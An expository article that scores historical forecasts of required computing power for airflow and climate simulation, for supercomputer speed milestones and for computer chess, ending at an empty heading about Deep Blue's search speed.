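# Past forecasts of the computing power needed for hard simulations and games, and how they turned out

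## How a forecast of required computing power is built and scored

A forecast of required computing power estimates how many arithmetic operations a computer must perform to solve a given problem, and usually the year when machines will be able to perform them. Scientists have made such forecasts for about a century, for problems that include predicting the weather, computing the airflow around an aircraft, folding a protein, simulating a brain, and beating the best human players at chess and Go. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so we can now compare the estimates with what happened. Some problems were solved early because someone found a method that needed less computation, and others took longer because they required more than the forecaster had accounted for.

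Which of these happened more often matters outside the history of computing, because many forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities have the same form. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report the most influential of those made in the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system and how fast the number of operations developers could afford was growing, then combined the two into a forecast centred on the 2050s. A forecast built this way is a compute-anchored timeline.

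### Units and the formula

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A job of 10^12 FLOP takes about 17 minutes on a machine running at 10^9 FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a job of 10^16 FLOP is four orders of magnitude larger and would take the same machine nearly four months.

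Required compute is the number of operations a forecaster says a task will need. For a simulation that divides space into cells and moves forward in small steps of time, it is a product of three numbers:

required compute = number of elements × number of time steps × operations per element per step

Compute supply is the computing power that a given budget buys in a given year. If supply grows by a steady percentage, the forecast year follows from the size of the gap:

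forecast year = base year + log10(required compute ÷ compute available now) × years per tenfold gain in supply

The growth rate usually comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two in 1975. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that people soon extended the law to computing speed, with a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes five years, compared with 6.6 years when the doubling time is two years.

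A simulation might divide a cube of air into a million cells, 100 along each side. Running it for 1,000 time steps at 1,000 operations per cell per step takes 10^12 FLOP. Making the grid ten times finer in every direction requires 1,000 times as many cells and ten times as many time steps, so the finer run takes 10^16 FLOP, 10,000 times as much. It needs more time steps because of the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition, a stability rule that limits the length of a step based on the wind speed and grid spacing. Roughly, the air must not cross more than one cell in a step, or errors grow until they make the result useless. If available computing power grows tenfold every five years, the finer run becomes feasible 20 years after the coarser one.

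Suppose a task needs 10,000 times the computing power now available, and available power grows tenfold every five years. The forecast wait is then 20 years. If the forecaster misjudged the required computing power by a factor of 100, the wait is 30 years if the true requirement is higher and ten if it is lower. If the requirement was right but a tenfold gain takes seven years, the wait is 28 years. A hundredfold error in the requirement shifts the date by the same ten years whether the gap is four orders of magnitude or twelve, but an error in the growth rate shifts it more as the gap widens.

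### Two forecasts in this form

The Boeing researcher Spalart (2000), in *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations*, applied this arithmetic to the flow over a complete airliner or car. For seven methods he listed the number of grid points, the number of time steps and the year in which the method would be "ready". He estimated that the most demanding method, direct numerical simulation, which computes every eddy down to the smallest, would need 10^16 grid points and 10^7.7 (about 50 million) time steps. He assumed that a very large computation in 2000 took about 10^15 operations and that computing power grew fivefold every five years, or tenfold in a little over seven.

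Spalart's dates allow a check. One less demanding method, ready in 2000, had 10^8 points and 10^4 steps, so a total of 10^15 operations allows about a thousand per point per step. At that rate, the full simulation needs 10^26.7 FLOP, which is 11.7 orders of magnitude more, and computing power takes 84 years to grow that much. Spalart rounded to the nearest five years and gave 2080.

In *Mmm-k scale climate models*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2022) made the same calculation in a few sentences. Standard climate models with a grid of about one kilometre would need at least a million times more computation than current ones. Effective capacity was growing about tenfold per decade, so he did not expect such models to be standard before around 2080.

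The two dates coincide, even though the gaps differ by a factor of more than 100,000, because Schmidt assumed slower growth and started 22 years later. If speed doubled every 18 months, Schmidt's date would be 2052 and Spalart's about 2058.

| Assumed growth of supply | Years per tenfold gain | Wait for a 10,000-fold gap | Wait for a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5.0 | 20 years | 30 years |
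| Doubling every two years | 6.6 | 27 years | 40 years |
| Fivefold every five years (Spalart) | 7.2 | 29 years | 43 years |
| Tenfold every ten years (Schmidt) | 10 | 40 years | 60 years |

### Where the inputs can fail

A forecast depends a good deal on how its target is defined. Muehlhauser (2019) surveyed old predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. He cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy counts as reliable. Chess targets are easier to define because the Elo rating measures playing strength, on a scale where a player rated 200 higher scores about three quarters of the points. A precise date can still rest on a generous definition. Spalart called a simulation "ready" when the largest machines could run it as a showpiece, with everyday industrial use to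 come later.

The target also includes how quickly the simulation must finish. In *Towards Ultra-High Resolution Models of Climate and Weather*, Wehner, Oliker and Shalf (2008) required a climate model to run 1,000 times faster than real time, so that a thousand simulated years take one year. A weather forecast has to run only ten times faster than real time, so the same model on the same grid needs a hundredth of the computing speed. If computing speed grows tenfold every five years, the weather forecast becomes possible ten years before the climate run.

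The computing power a simulation needs also depends on what the modeller chooses to refine. Wehner and colleagues counted the operations of an existing atmospheric model on grids of 200, 100 and 50 kilometres and extrapolated to 1.6 kilometres. They kept the number of vertical layers at 26, so only the two horizontal dimensions and the time step became finer. A 32-fold refinement raised the required speed about 29,000-fold, close to the cube of 32. Refining the vertical by the same factor would give the fourth power, about a million. The Australian projections site Climate Change in Australia gives a rule of thumb between these two, about ten times the computing power for each doubling of resolution. Schmidt uses the same figure and explains that vertical detail usually grows less than horizontal detail. A tenfold refinement therefore needs 1,000 times the computing power under the cube rule,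 about 2,100 times under the rule of thumb and 10,000 times under the fourth-power rule. If available computing power grows tenfold every five years, the choice of rule moves the forecast date by up to five years.

The supply of computing power can grow faster or slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's plus a constant trend and a random shock. Later shocks do not reliably cancel earlier ones. If the shocks are independent, the typical error they cause grows with the square root of the number of years ahead, while the error from misjudging the trend grows in direct proportion to the number of years. A single date 80 years out, such as Spalart's, therefore omits a wide range of possible dates, even if the estimate of required compute is exact.

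Better algorithms also increase the effective supply of computing power. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a fixed result on the same hardware. Effective compute is the number of operations used, which depends on hardware and spending, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a laboratory uses three times as many operations as last year and each achieves twice as much, its effective compute has grown sixfold. According to Astral Codex Ten, this input was the largest source of error in Cotra's date: effective compute was expected to grow 3.6 times a year, but the observed figure was 10.7.

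The formula has no term for knowledge or data. It gives the year in which a run becomes affordable, which is the year of success only if somebody knows what to run. Wehner and colleagues thought the hardware for a kilometre-scale model would probably arrive before a credible model did. The existing code, for example, assumed that gravity and vertical pressure differences balance in the atmosphere, an approximation that breaks down on fine grids. Measurements can also be missing. Schmidt mentions the water-filled cavities under Antarctic ice shelves, where the ocean melts the ice from below. Nobody knows the shape of these cavities well enough to put it into a model.

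### Date error and compute error

Two scores measure these failures separately. Date error is the forecast year minus the year someone reached the target, so it is positive when success came earlier than forecast and negative when it came later. Compute error is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of forecast compute to compute used. For a forecast of 10^20 FLOP, the compute error is +3 if the successful run used 10^17 FLOP and −2 if it used 10^22.

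The date alone can mislead, because mistakes about cost and mistakes about supply can cancel. Provided that someone runs the computation as soon as the assumed budget can buy it, the relation between the scores is exact:

date error = compute error × assumed years per tenfold gain + (assumed − actual years per tenfold gain) × orders of magnitude actually closed

A forecast can get the date right even when both of its inputs are wrong. The forecaster in the earlier example expected a 10,000-fold gap to close in 20 years, with speed doubling every 18 months. If someone finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing power, the gap shrinks to 1,000-fold. If speed also doubles only every two years, each tenfold gain takes 6.6 years, and the three gains needed still take 20 years. Spending can also change the date error without changing the compute error. A sponsor who spends ten times the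 assumed budget brings the date forward by the time one tenfold gain would take.

Compute error can mislead because a successful run shows only that a certain amount of computation was enough, not that less would have failed. A negative score may therefore partly reflect a wasteful program, while a positive score means the forecast was at least as far too high as the score indicates. If a forecast already allows for algorithmic progress by stating the requirement in effective compute, the actual figure must also be in effective compute, or the same improvement counts twice.

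Learned models, programs whose developers fit their behaviour to data instead of writing it from rules or physical equations, need a lot of computing power for training and a little for each use. Which of these to compare with an earlier estimate depends on what the forecaster was estimating. An estimate of the computing power needed to produce tomorrow's weather forecast should be compared with one use of the trained model, but if the estimate was for achieving a result for the first time, however much computing power that took, the comparison has to include training.

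A score measures how far a forecast missed, and three terms describe the cause. A shortcut is a method that reaches the stated target with far fewer operations than the forecast assumed. Hidden complexity is something the target turned out to need that the forecast left out, such as finer detail, missing data or unknown laws. Target drift is a change, after the forecast was made, in what counts as success. Drift is easy to confuse with a shortcut. For example, a program that predicts only a protein's final shape does not refute a forecast of the computing power needed to simulate how the protein folds, movement by movement. An honest entry records that the program gets no score against the original target, and also gives its score against the new one, which may be very large and positive.

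### Targets nobody has reached

A forecast can sometimes be partly scored before its target is reached. If the forecast year is still in the future, as with Spalart's 2080, the date can't be scored unless someone succeeds early. If the year has passed without success, the date error has an upper limit. For example, a target forecast for 2000 and still unmet in 2026 has a date error below −26. Compute error has a similar limit only if someone has made a serious attempt. If the forecast was 10^20 FLOP and a team has used 10^22 FLOP on an approach without reaching the target, the compute error for that approach is below −2. If nobody has used even the forecast amount, the compute estimate remains untested, even if the forecast year is long past.

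Leaving out cases that are still open would bias the result, because they are disproportionately the hard ones and a list of finished cases would favour problems that had shortcuts. Counting every open case as a failure is too harsh on forecasts whose dates have not arrived. Richard Albright faced this choice in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), for which eight experts graded 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the scale had a separate grade, "Not Yet", for innovations that might still happen. The deadline had passed, so that grade counted against a forecast. About 45% of the forecasts passed, whereas Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates.

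### The selection problem

Any collection of old forecasts depends on which ones people remembered. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with writers who think it feasible listing prescient predictions and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. Estimates of computing power probably suffer from this more than most, because once a machine has won at some game, people are more likely to retell a forecast that it would need a century than one that was off by three years. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. If the errors in a collection run mostly in one direction, the cause may therefore be something about computing problems, or only which forecasts people repeat.

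Many of the forecasters were also asking for something, which can distort the requirement they state. A scientist asking for a supercomputer has reason to describe a requirement that the present machine can't meet but the next one could. Spalart wrote of his own field that presenting turbulence as the only obstacle to computing airflow might help research funding but was not accurate. Schmidt thought colleagues who were calling for kilometre-scale climate models had somewhat oversold both the benefits and the timeline. Outside computing, Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The direction of the distortion depends on what the forecaster was asking for, so no single correction removes it.

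Few old forecasts give a compute figure, a target and a date together. Many give only a date, and anyone who estimates the missing figure decades later already knows the outcome, which can bias the estimate. Even fewer state probabilities, so it is often unclear whether the forecaster would have thought a 20-year miss possible. Weather, climate and airflow forecasts also share much of their physics and many of the same computers, so counting them as separate trials overstates the evidence.

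Forecasts of supply can avoid much of this. Farmer and Lafond took cost records for 53 technologies and used one fixed rule to forecast later costs from the data available at past dates, without relying on anyone's memory. There is no such series for required compute, because each problem usually provides only one measurement, when it is first solved, and the only earlier figures are the forecasters' own.

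## How well the growth of computing power itself was forecast

Forecasters have usually assumed that the fastest machines become ten times faster every four to seven years. Van Gunsteren and Berendsen (1990), in *Computer Simulation of Molecular Dynamics*, put the figure at six years and expected parallel machines to sustain that rate. A 2006 review of the same field assumed five years. Spalart's airflow forecast used the slowest rate, tenfold in a little over seven years. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005), in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, measured growth of about 1.8-fold a year since 1993, or tenfold in just under four years.

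### The record since 1993

Twice a year since June 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest reported computers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of linear equations. A teraflop machine performs 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop machine 10^15 and an exaflop machine 10^18. The fastest machine on the first list ran at 59.7 gigaflops, or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. The top speed therefore grew 37-million-fold in 33 years, or an average of tenfold every 4.4 years.

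The pace varied a good deal. Top speed grew tenfold every 3.5 years until the first petaflop machine in June 2008, and every 4.6 years from then until the first exaflop machine in June 2022. It has only doubled since, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take 13 years. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November 2026 and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Four years is a short period, though, and one large purchase could change the figure. Owners also choose whether to report their machines, and LineShine had never appeared on the list before it ranked first.

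The bottom of the TOP500 list gives a steadier measure of growth because no single purchase moves it much. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) reports that the performance of the last-placed system grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that. A tenfold gain therefore took 5.3 years at the later rate, up from 3.6.

### When petaflop and exaflop machines were expected

Forecasts of when computers would reach a petaflop did well. A draft workshop report, *Applications and Algorithm Challenges for PetaFLOPS Computing* (1996), predicted that petaflop machines would be feasible within twenty years. In 1999, Strohmaier and his co-authors extrapolated from the TOP500 list and predicted one by about 2009. Dongarra and Walker gave the same year in *The Quest for Petascale Computing* (2001). IBM's Roadrunner passed a petaflop in June 2008.

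Forecasters were much less successful at predicting how the machines would be built. Dongarra and Walker described a project to build a petaflop computer by 2010 from 2,048 superconducting processors, which would run at 150 gigahertz and need cooling to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Roadrunner instead combined two kinds of conventional silicon chip, as HPCwire's *Run up to petaflops* (2008) reported. According to the same article, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory expected 2.5 petaflops by 2010 from processors running at 4.8 gigahertz. China's Tianhe-1A reached 2.57 petaflops that year, but processor clocks had stalled at about 3 gigahertz. This suggests that the trend in total speed was easier to forecast than the technology behind it.

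The next milestones came late. Strohmaier and colleagues expected 100 petaflops around or shortly after 2015, and Gietl and Meuer (2009), in *The Top Trends in High Performance Computing*, expected it in 2016. China's Sunway TaihuLight came close in 2016, with 93 petaflops on Linpack and a theoretical peak of 125. Summit was the first machine to pass 100 on Linpack, in June 2018 (Getov 2020, *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?*). Gietl and Meuer noted that the last two 1,000-fold gains, from gigaflops to teraflops and from teraflops to petaflops, had each taken 11 years. At that pace, supercomputers would have reached an exaflop in 2019, but Summit still led the list that year at 149 petaflops, 0.8 orders of magnitude short.

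| Milestone | Basis of the date | Expected | Reached | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 teraflops | TOP500 trend in 1999 | 2005 | 2005 | 0 |
| 1 petaflop | 1996 workshop draft | by 2016 | 2008 | up to +8 |
| 1 petaflop | TOP500 trend in 1999 and 2001 | 2009 | 2008 | +1 |
| 100 petaflops | Strohmaier and colleagues | 2015 | 2018 | −3 |
| 100 petaflops | Gietl and Meuer | 2016 | 2018 | −2 |
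| 1 exaflop | 11 years per thousandfold gain | 2019 | 2022 | −3 |

In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked a panel of engineers whether an exaflop machine could exist by 2015 within 20 megawatts and 500 racks. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011), a magazine article by the panel's leader, describes how the panel designed a machine rather than just extrapolating past growth. The design used a chip with 742 slow processor cores and would have needed 583 racks and 67 megawatts, so the panel's 2008 report rejected the 2015 date. A later study put the power nearer 500 megawatts. Kogge added that such a machine might not be possible at any time in the foreseeable future.

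Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached 1.102 exaflops in June 2022 while drawing 21.1 megawatts, according to TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). The panel was right about 2015, but Kogge's longer-range pessimism was proved wrong within 11 years. DARPA's 20-megawatt limit held up well. At 10^18 operations a second, it allowed 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and Frontier used 19.

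### Why growth slowed

For decades chipmakers gained speed by shrinking transistors. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

When engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k, its capacitance fell by the same factor. They could also lower the voltage by k and raise the clock frequency by k, so each transistor used 1/k² as much power. The same area then held k² times as many transistors, so the chip gave off no more heat per square millimetre even though it ran faster. This is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

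Dennard scaling, which let smaller transistors run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, ended in the mid-2000s because voltage could not keep falling. Operating voltages settled at around one volt, since lower ones make circuits slower and more prone to errors. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's area and raising the clock speed 1.4-fold doubles the heat per unit of area. Even at a fixed clock speed, the heat rises 1.4-fold. The semiconductor industry's forecast, which Dongarra and Walker cited in 2001, was that clock speeds would reach 6 gigahertz by 2009, but LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz.

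After clock speeds stalled, designers had to get more of the growth from extra cores. Adding processors had already supplied nearly half of the earlier growth. Strohmaier and colleagues split the 1.8-fold annual gain into 1.29-fold from more processors per machine and 1.40-fold from faster processors. Larger machines also need more money and electricity.

The slowdown first appeared at the bottom of the list in 2008, during a recession, but giant new machines kept it from showing in the combined speed of all 500 machines until 2013. The Next Platform (2019) reported that growth stayed lower well after the recession, and that Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* also attributes the slowdown to buyers holding on to their budgets while they waited for exascale technology. That would explain a pause, but hardly a slowdown lasting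 more than a decade.

### Peak speed and usable speed

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Dongarra and Walker expected that by 2010 one memory access would take more than 400 processor clock cycles. In the LineShine machine, for example, each 304-core chip has about 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth to its fastest main memory (Dongarra 2026). Based on the machine's total peak speed, each chip can perform about 60 trillion operations a second, so memory supplies about 0.07 bytes per operation. An operation with two inputs and one result involves 24 bytes. If every number had to travel to or from memory, the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

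Linpack avoids most of this traffic by reusing each number many times while it is close to the processor. A second benchmark, HPCG, resembles simulations that sweep repeatedly through a large grid and do little arithmetic on each value. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku, which led the main list from 2020 to 2022, reaches 16. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG.

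Kogge's warning about power looks more accurate when judged by HPCG than by Linpack. He thought that a conventional design could at best reach 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation by 2015, including the energy used to move data. Frontier uses 19 picojoules per operation on Linpack. On HPCG it reaches only 14 petaflops, which works out at about 1,750 picojoules per operation if it draws the same power as on Linpack.

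Real programs usually fall between the two benchmarks. In 2011, Kogge estimated that they ran at 5 to 10% of peak speed. A forecaster who divides required compute by peak speed will therefore underestimate the run time by a factor of 10 to 20. Extrapolating from a measured run avoids this error if the usable fraction of peak speed stays constant. If that fraction falls, usable speed grows more slowly than the speeds on the TOP500 list.

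### Supply as a decision

Growth in computing power also depends on someone buying the machines. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) so that the weapons laboratories could assess warheads by simulation. The programme aimed for about 100 teraflops by 2004. Dongarra and Walker's trend line reached that level in 2005.

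ASCI paid for a series of record-setting computers. ASCI Red had a peak of 1.8 teraflops in 1997, and ASCI White reached 12.3 in 2000. In November 2004 a quarter-size version of BlueGene/L, built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had a peak of 92 teraflops, and a year later the machine had grown to 367. The programme therefore reached its target speed about a year late, with a machine almost four times as fast as planned. But BlueGene/L was unusual: IBM had cut its memory drastically to save space and power, and many doubted that it would work as a general-purpose computer.

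Outsiders can't easily judge whether 100 teraflops was enough for the weapons work, because the results are secret. Dongarra and Walker's article already listed care of the nuclear stockpile among the tasks likely to benefit from a petaflop. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, got Roadrunner in 2008, and Livermore's El Capitan now runs at 1.8 exaflops, 18,000 times the original target. The laboratories clearly had uses for more speed, but it's unclear from the purchases alone whether the first estimate was too low because of hidden complexity or whether the laboratories later asked harder questions, which would be target drift.

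Kogge lists the fastest machine in 12 Novembers between 1993 and 2010, and seven of those machines belonged to US weapons laboratories. A forecaster who extended that trend was also forecasting one government's willingness to pay. Japan also spent heavily, putting about $500 million into the Earth Simulator, a climate research machine that surprised American experts when it took first place in 2002. The US Exascale Computing Project (2017) planned to spend $3.5 to $5.7 billion over seven years. The willingness to pay for speed extended to electricity. ASCI Red drew 0.8 megawatts and LineShine draws 42, so about 1.7 of the 6.2 orders of magnitude in speed gained between them came from using more power.

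AI companies have gone much further. *Ride the Wave* describes a computing market that AI now dominates, with energy and cooling demands in the hundreds of megawatts. A 300-megawatt site draws seven times as much power as LineShine. Chips have improved far less over the past few years, at least in the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack requires. Frontier performed 52 billion operations per second per watt in 2022, and the most efficient machine on the June 2026 list performs 73 billion, 40% more. Most of a sevenfold increase in speed at that precision would therefore have to come from buying more chips.

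AI programs also tolerate less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. On a benchmark that allows mixed precision, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops, which is more than nine times its Linpack speed and twice LineShine's speed on the same benchmark. A machine that SoftBank built for AI runs 24 times as fast on this benchmark as on Linpack. Comparing an AI training run with a TOP500 speed without adjusting for precision can therefore introduce an error of an order of magnitude, separate from any error in the forecast itself.

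### How large the errors were

We can score each of the four growth rates by applying it to the fastest machine at about the time of the forecast and comparing the result with LineShine's peak. The first comparison starts in 1993 because the list did not exist in 1990. A positive error in the gain means the forecaster expected too much growth.

| Assumed growth | Starting point | Expected gain by June 2026 (orders of magnitude) | Actual gain | Error in gain | Date error (years) |
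|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold per 6 years (van Gunsteren and Berendsen, 1990) | Nov 1993 | 5.4 | 7.1 | −1.6 | +10 |
| Fivefold per 5 years (Spalart, 2000) | Nov 2000 | 3.6 | 5.3 | −1.8 | +13 |
| 1.8-fold per year (Strohmaier and colleagues, 2005) | Nov 2004 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | −4 |
| Tenfold per 5 years (2006 review) | Nov 2005 | 4.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 | −1 |

The two older forecasts were too cautious and the two later ones too optimistic, so there is no consistent bias to correct. The forecast rate closest to actual growth, tenfold every five years, matches the average that Strohmaier and colleagues found over six decades of computing. Their 2005 forecast used a faster rate, taken from the 12 years just before Dennard scaling ended. One accurate forecast is weak evidence for preferring long averages, but the 2005 forecast shows the risk of assuming that a recent period of fast growth will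 continue.

Trend forecasts of available computing power missed by up to three years and by less than one order of magnitude over about a decade. Over 20 to 33 years, they missed by one to 13 years and by up to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Simulations limited by memory may have gained less than these peak speeds imply. If a program used 5 to 10% of peak speed in 2011 and uses 1% now, its speed has grown by 0.7 to 1 order of magnitude less than peak speed has. Even with that shortfall added, errors in forecasting computing power are too small to explain a forecast that missed by half a century or by a factor of a million.

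## Chess: extrapolating playing strength from search speed

The Elo scale rates both people and programs, so forecasters could estimate how much a faster machine improved a program's rating and extrapolate to the world champion's. We can check those forecasts against the result of May 1997, when IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York.

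### How a chess program searches

A program of this period listed every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to a chosen depth, measured in plies. A ply is a move by one side. An evaluation function then scored each final position by adding up values for the pieces and for features such as pawn structure and king safety. The program worked backwards from those scores, choosing the highest-scoring move on its own turns and the lowest-scoring move on its opponent's, until it reached the best first move.

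A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees a score of 3. If it then finds a reply to move B that holds the score to 2, it can drop B without checking the other replies, because the opponent can always choose that one. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that if the program examines good moves first, the growth factor falls to roughly its square root, which for 38 is 6.2. With a factor of six, an eight-ply search covers about 1.7 million positions instead of 4.3 trillion.

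Stopping every line at the same depth causes errors. If a player wins a knight for a pawn on the eighth ply but would lose that gain on the ninth, an eight-ply search still counts it. Programs therefore follow captures past the fixed depth until the position is quiet.

### Belle and the value of a ply

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building a special-purpose chess computer called Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. At that speed, examining 1.7 million positions would take about ten seconds, and examining 4.3 trillion would take about ten months.

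Thompson measured the value of depth by having Belle play itself, with one side searching deeper than the other. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, summarises the results. In the first experiment, which Thompson published in 1982, Belle played 100 games at depths of three to eight plies and gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. A second, with Condon, ran to 300 games at depths of four to nine and gave 217. Programmers rounded this to 200 points per ply. Since each ply costs six times as many positions, the rule converts speed into strength:

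rating gain = 200 × log(new speed ÷ old speed) ÷ log 6

A doubling of speed is then worth 77 points, and a tenfold gain 257.

The rule rested on little data. Each pairing in Thompson's experiments lasted only 20 games, and a 75% score over that many games is compatible with a true lead of anywhere from about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz concluded that none of the self-play experiments before his own had enough games to measure the gain reliably. But in the years after Thompson's experiments, several teams repeated the test with other programs and found average gains of around 200 points per ply, so the rule looked sound for the depths that machines had reached.

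In 2005, Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would play at world-class level, well enough to compete for the title but perhaps not to win it. Belle searched eight plies, and each extra ply took six times the work, so the program would need to search between 200 million and 1.2 billion positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in 1997 and searched all lines to an average depth of 12.2 plies. The compute error is therefore between +0.2 and +1.0 orders of magnitude, although Thompson knew the outcome when he gave this account.

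Others doubted that machines would search so deeply. Jim Gillogly's *Limitations of brute-force programs* (1981) put the theoretical limit for his program, TECH, at about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would have taken about 400,000 processors working in parallel, and delays from the speed of light ruled out using many more. Deep Blue searched to within one ply of that depth with 480 chips, because its designers had built the rules of chess into the circuits.

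### Forecasts of the year

The best-known forecast is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Sullivan (1997) reprinted the passage in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* and noted that it took 39 years. Simon and Newell didn't say how much computing power would be needed, so we can't tell how much of the error came from misjudging the problem and how much from misjudging the machines.

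David Levy, a Scottish international master, made money from this kind of optimism. In 1968 he bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him within ten years, and other computer scientists later joined McCarthy's side of the bet. In about 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 by 3.5 to 1.5. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that in 1984 a panel of experts at a computing conference still could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the top human.

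The machines then improved quickly. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and Levy by 4–0 in 1989. Keene (1989) reported in *Computer slayer* that Hans Berliner, whose program Hitech was a rival, predicted that computers would outplay the champion within four years.

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a computer would beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, includes a summary of their answers from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn. The mean was 2005 and the median apparently 2000. The mean leaves out people who answered "never", which makes the group look more optimistic than it was. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, said 1994. Robert Hyatt, author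 of the former champion program Cray Blitz, said 2000, and Levy said 2014. Four years later, Hyatt told the newsgroup that he had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 1998, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), came closest to the actual year, 1997.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast year | Date error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | 1968 | −29 |
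| Levy, from a line through past ratings | 1986 | 1994 | −3 |
| Berliner | 1989 | 1993 | −4 |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | 2000 | +3 |
| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | +8 |
| Levy, in the Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2014 | +17 |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | 1992 | −5 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 | +1 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | +13 to +23 |

Forecasters erred in both directions. Those who extrapolated from ratings or search speed expected the win three to five years too early, and the largest errors after 1958 came from two experts who had watched earlier predictions fail. Levy later attributed his caution to years of hearing people predict faster progress than occurred. Even in 1997, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

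### What Levy's line showed

The table gives 1994 as the forecast year, but Levy later remembered it as 1997. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he describes plotting the best results of chess programs against the year and drawing a best-fit straight line, which he says reached a match victory over the champion in 1997. He calls the prediction "spot on", and he gave the same year in the Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play*. But according to the newsgroup summary of his 1991 book with Newborn, the 1986 graph, which used results from 1967 to 1985, pointed to 1994.

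The summary is probably better evidence than Levy's two accounts. Its writer had no stake in the answer and posted it four years before the match, while Levy gave both of his accounts afterwards.

A difference between rating scales may explain the gap. Levy says that US ratings ran about 150 points above international ones, and programs usually earned theirs in American events. Hsu and colleagues list one program that reached average tournament standard, about 1500, in 1966, another that reached 2000 in 1979, and Belle at 2200 in 1983. A line through those three points rises about 40 points a year, so a 150-point change in the target moves the date by nearly four years. Kasparov's international rating in July 1986 was 2740, according to The Spectator (1986). The line reaches that rating in 1997, or in 2000 if 150 points are added to match the American scale. Levy used different data, so this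 shows only that a straight line could easily give either year, not which one he published.

Levy evidently had little faith in the line himself. Three years after drawing it, he gave the Edmonton survey a date 20 years later than the one in his book.

### A billion positions a second

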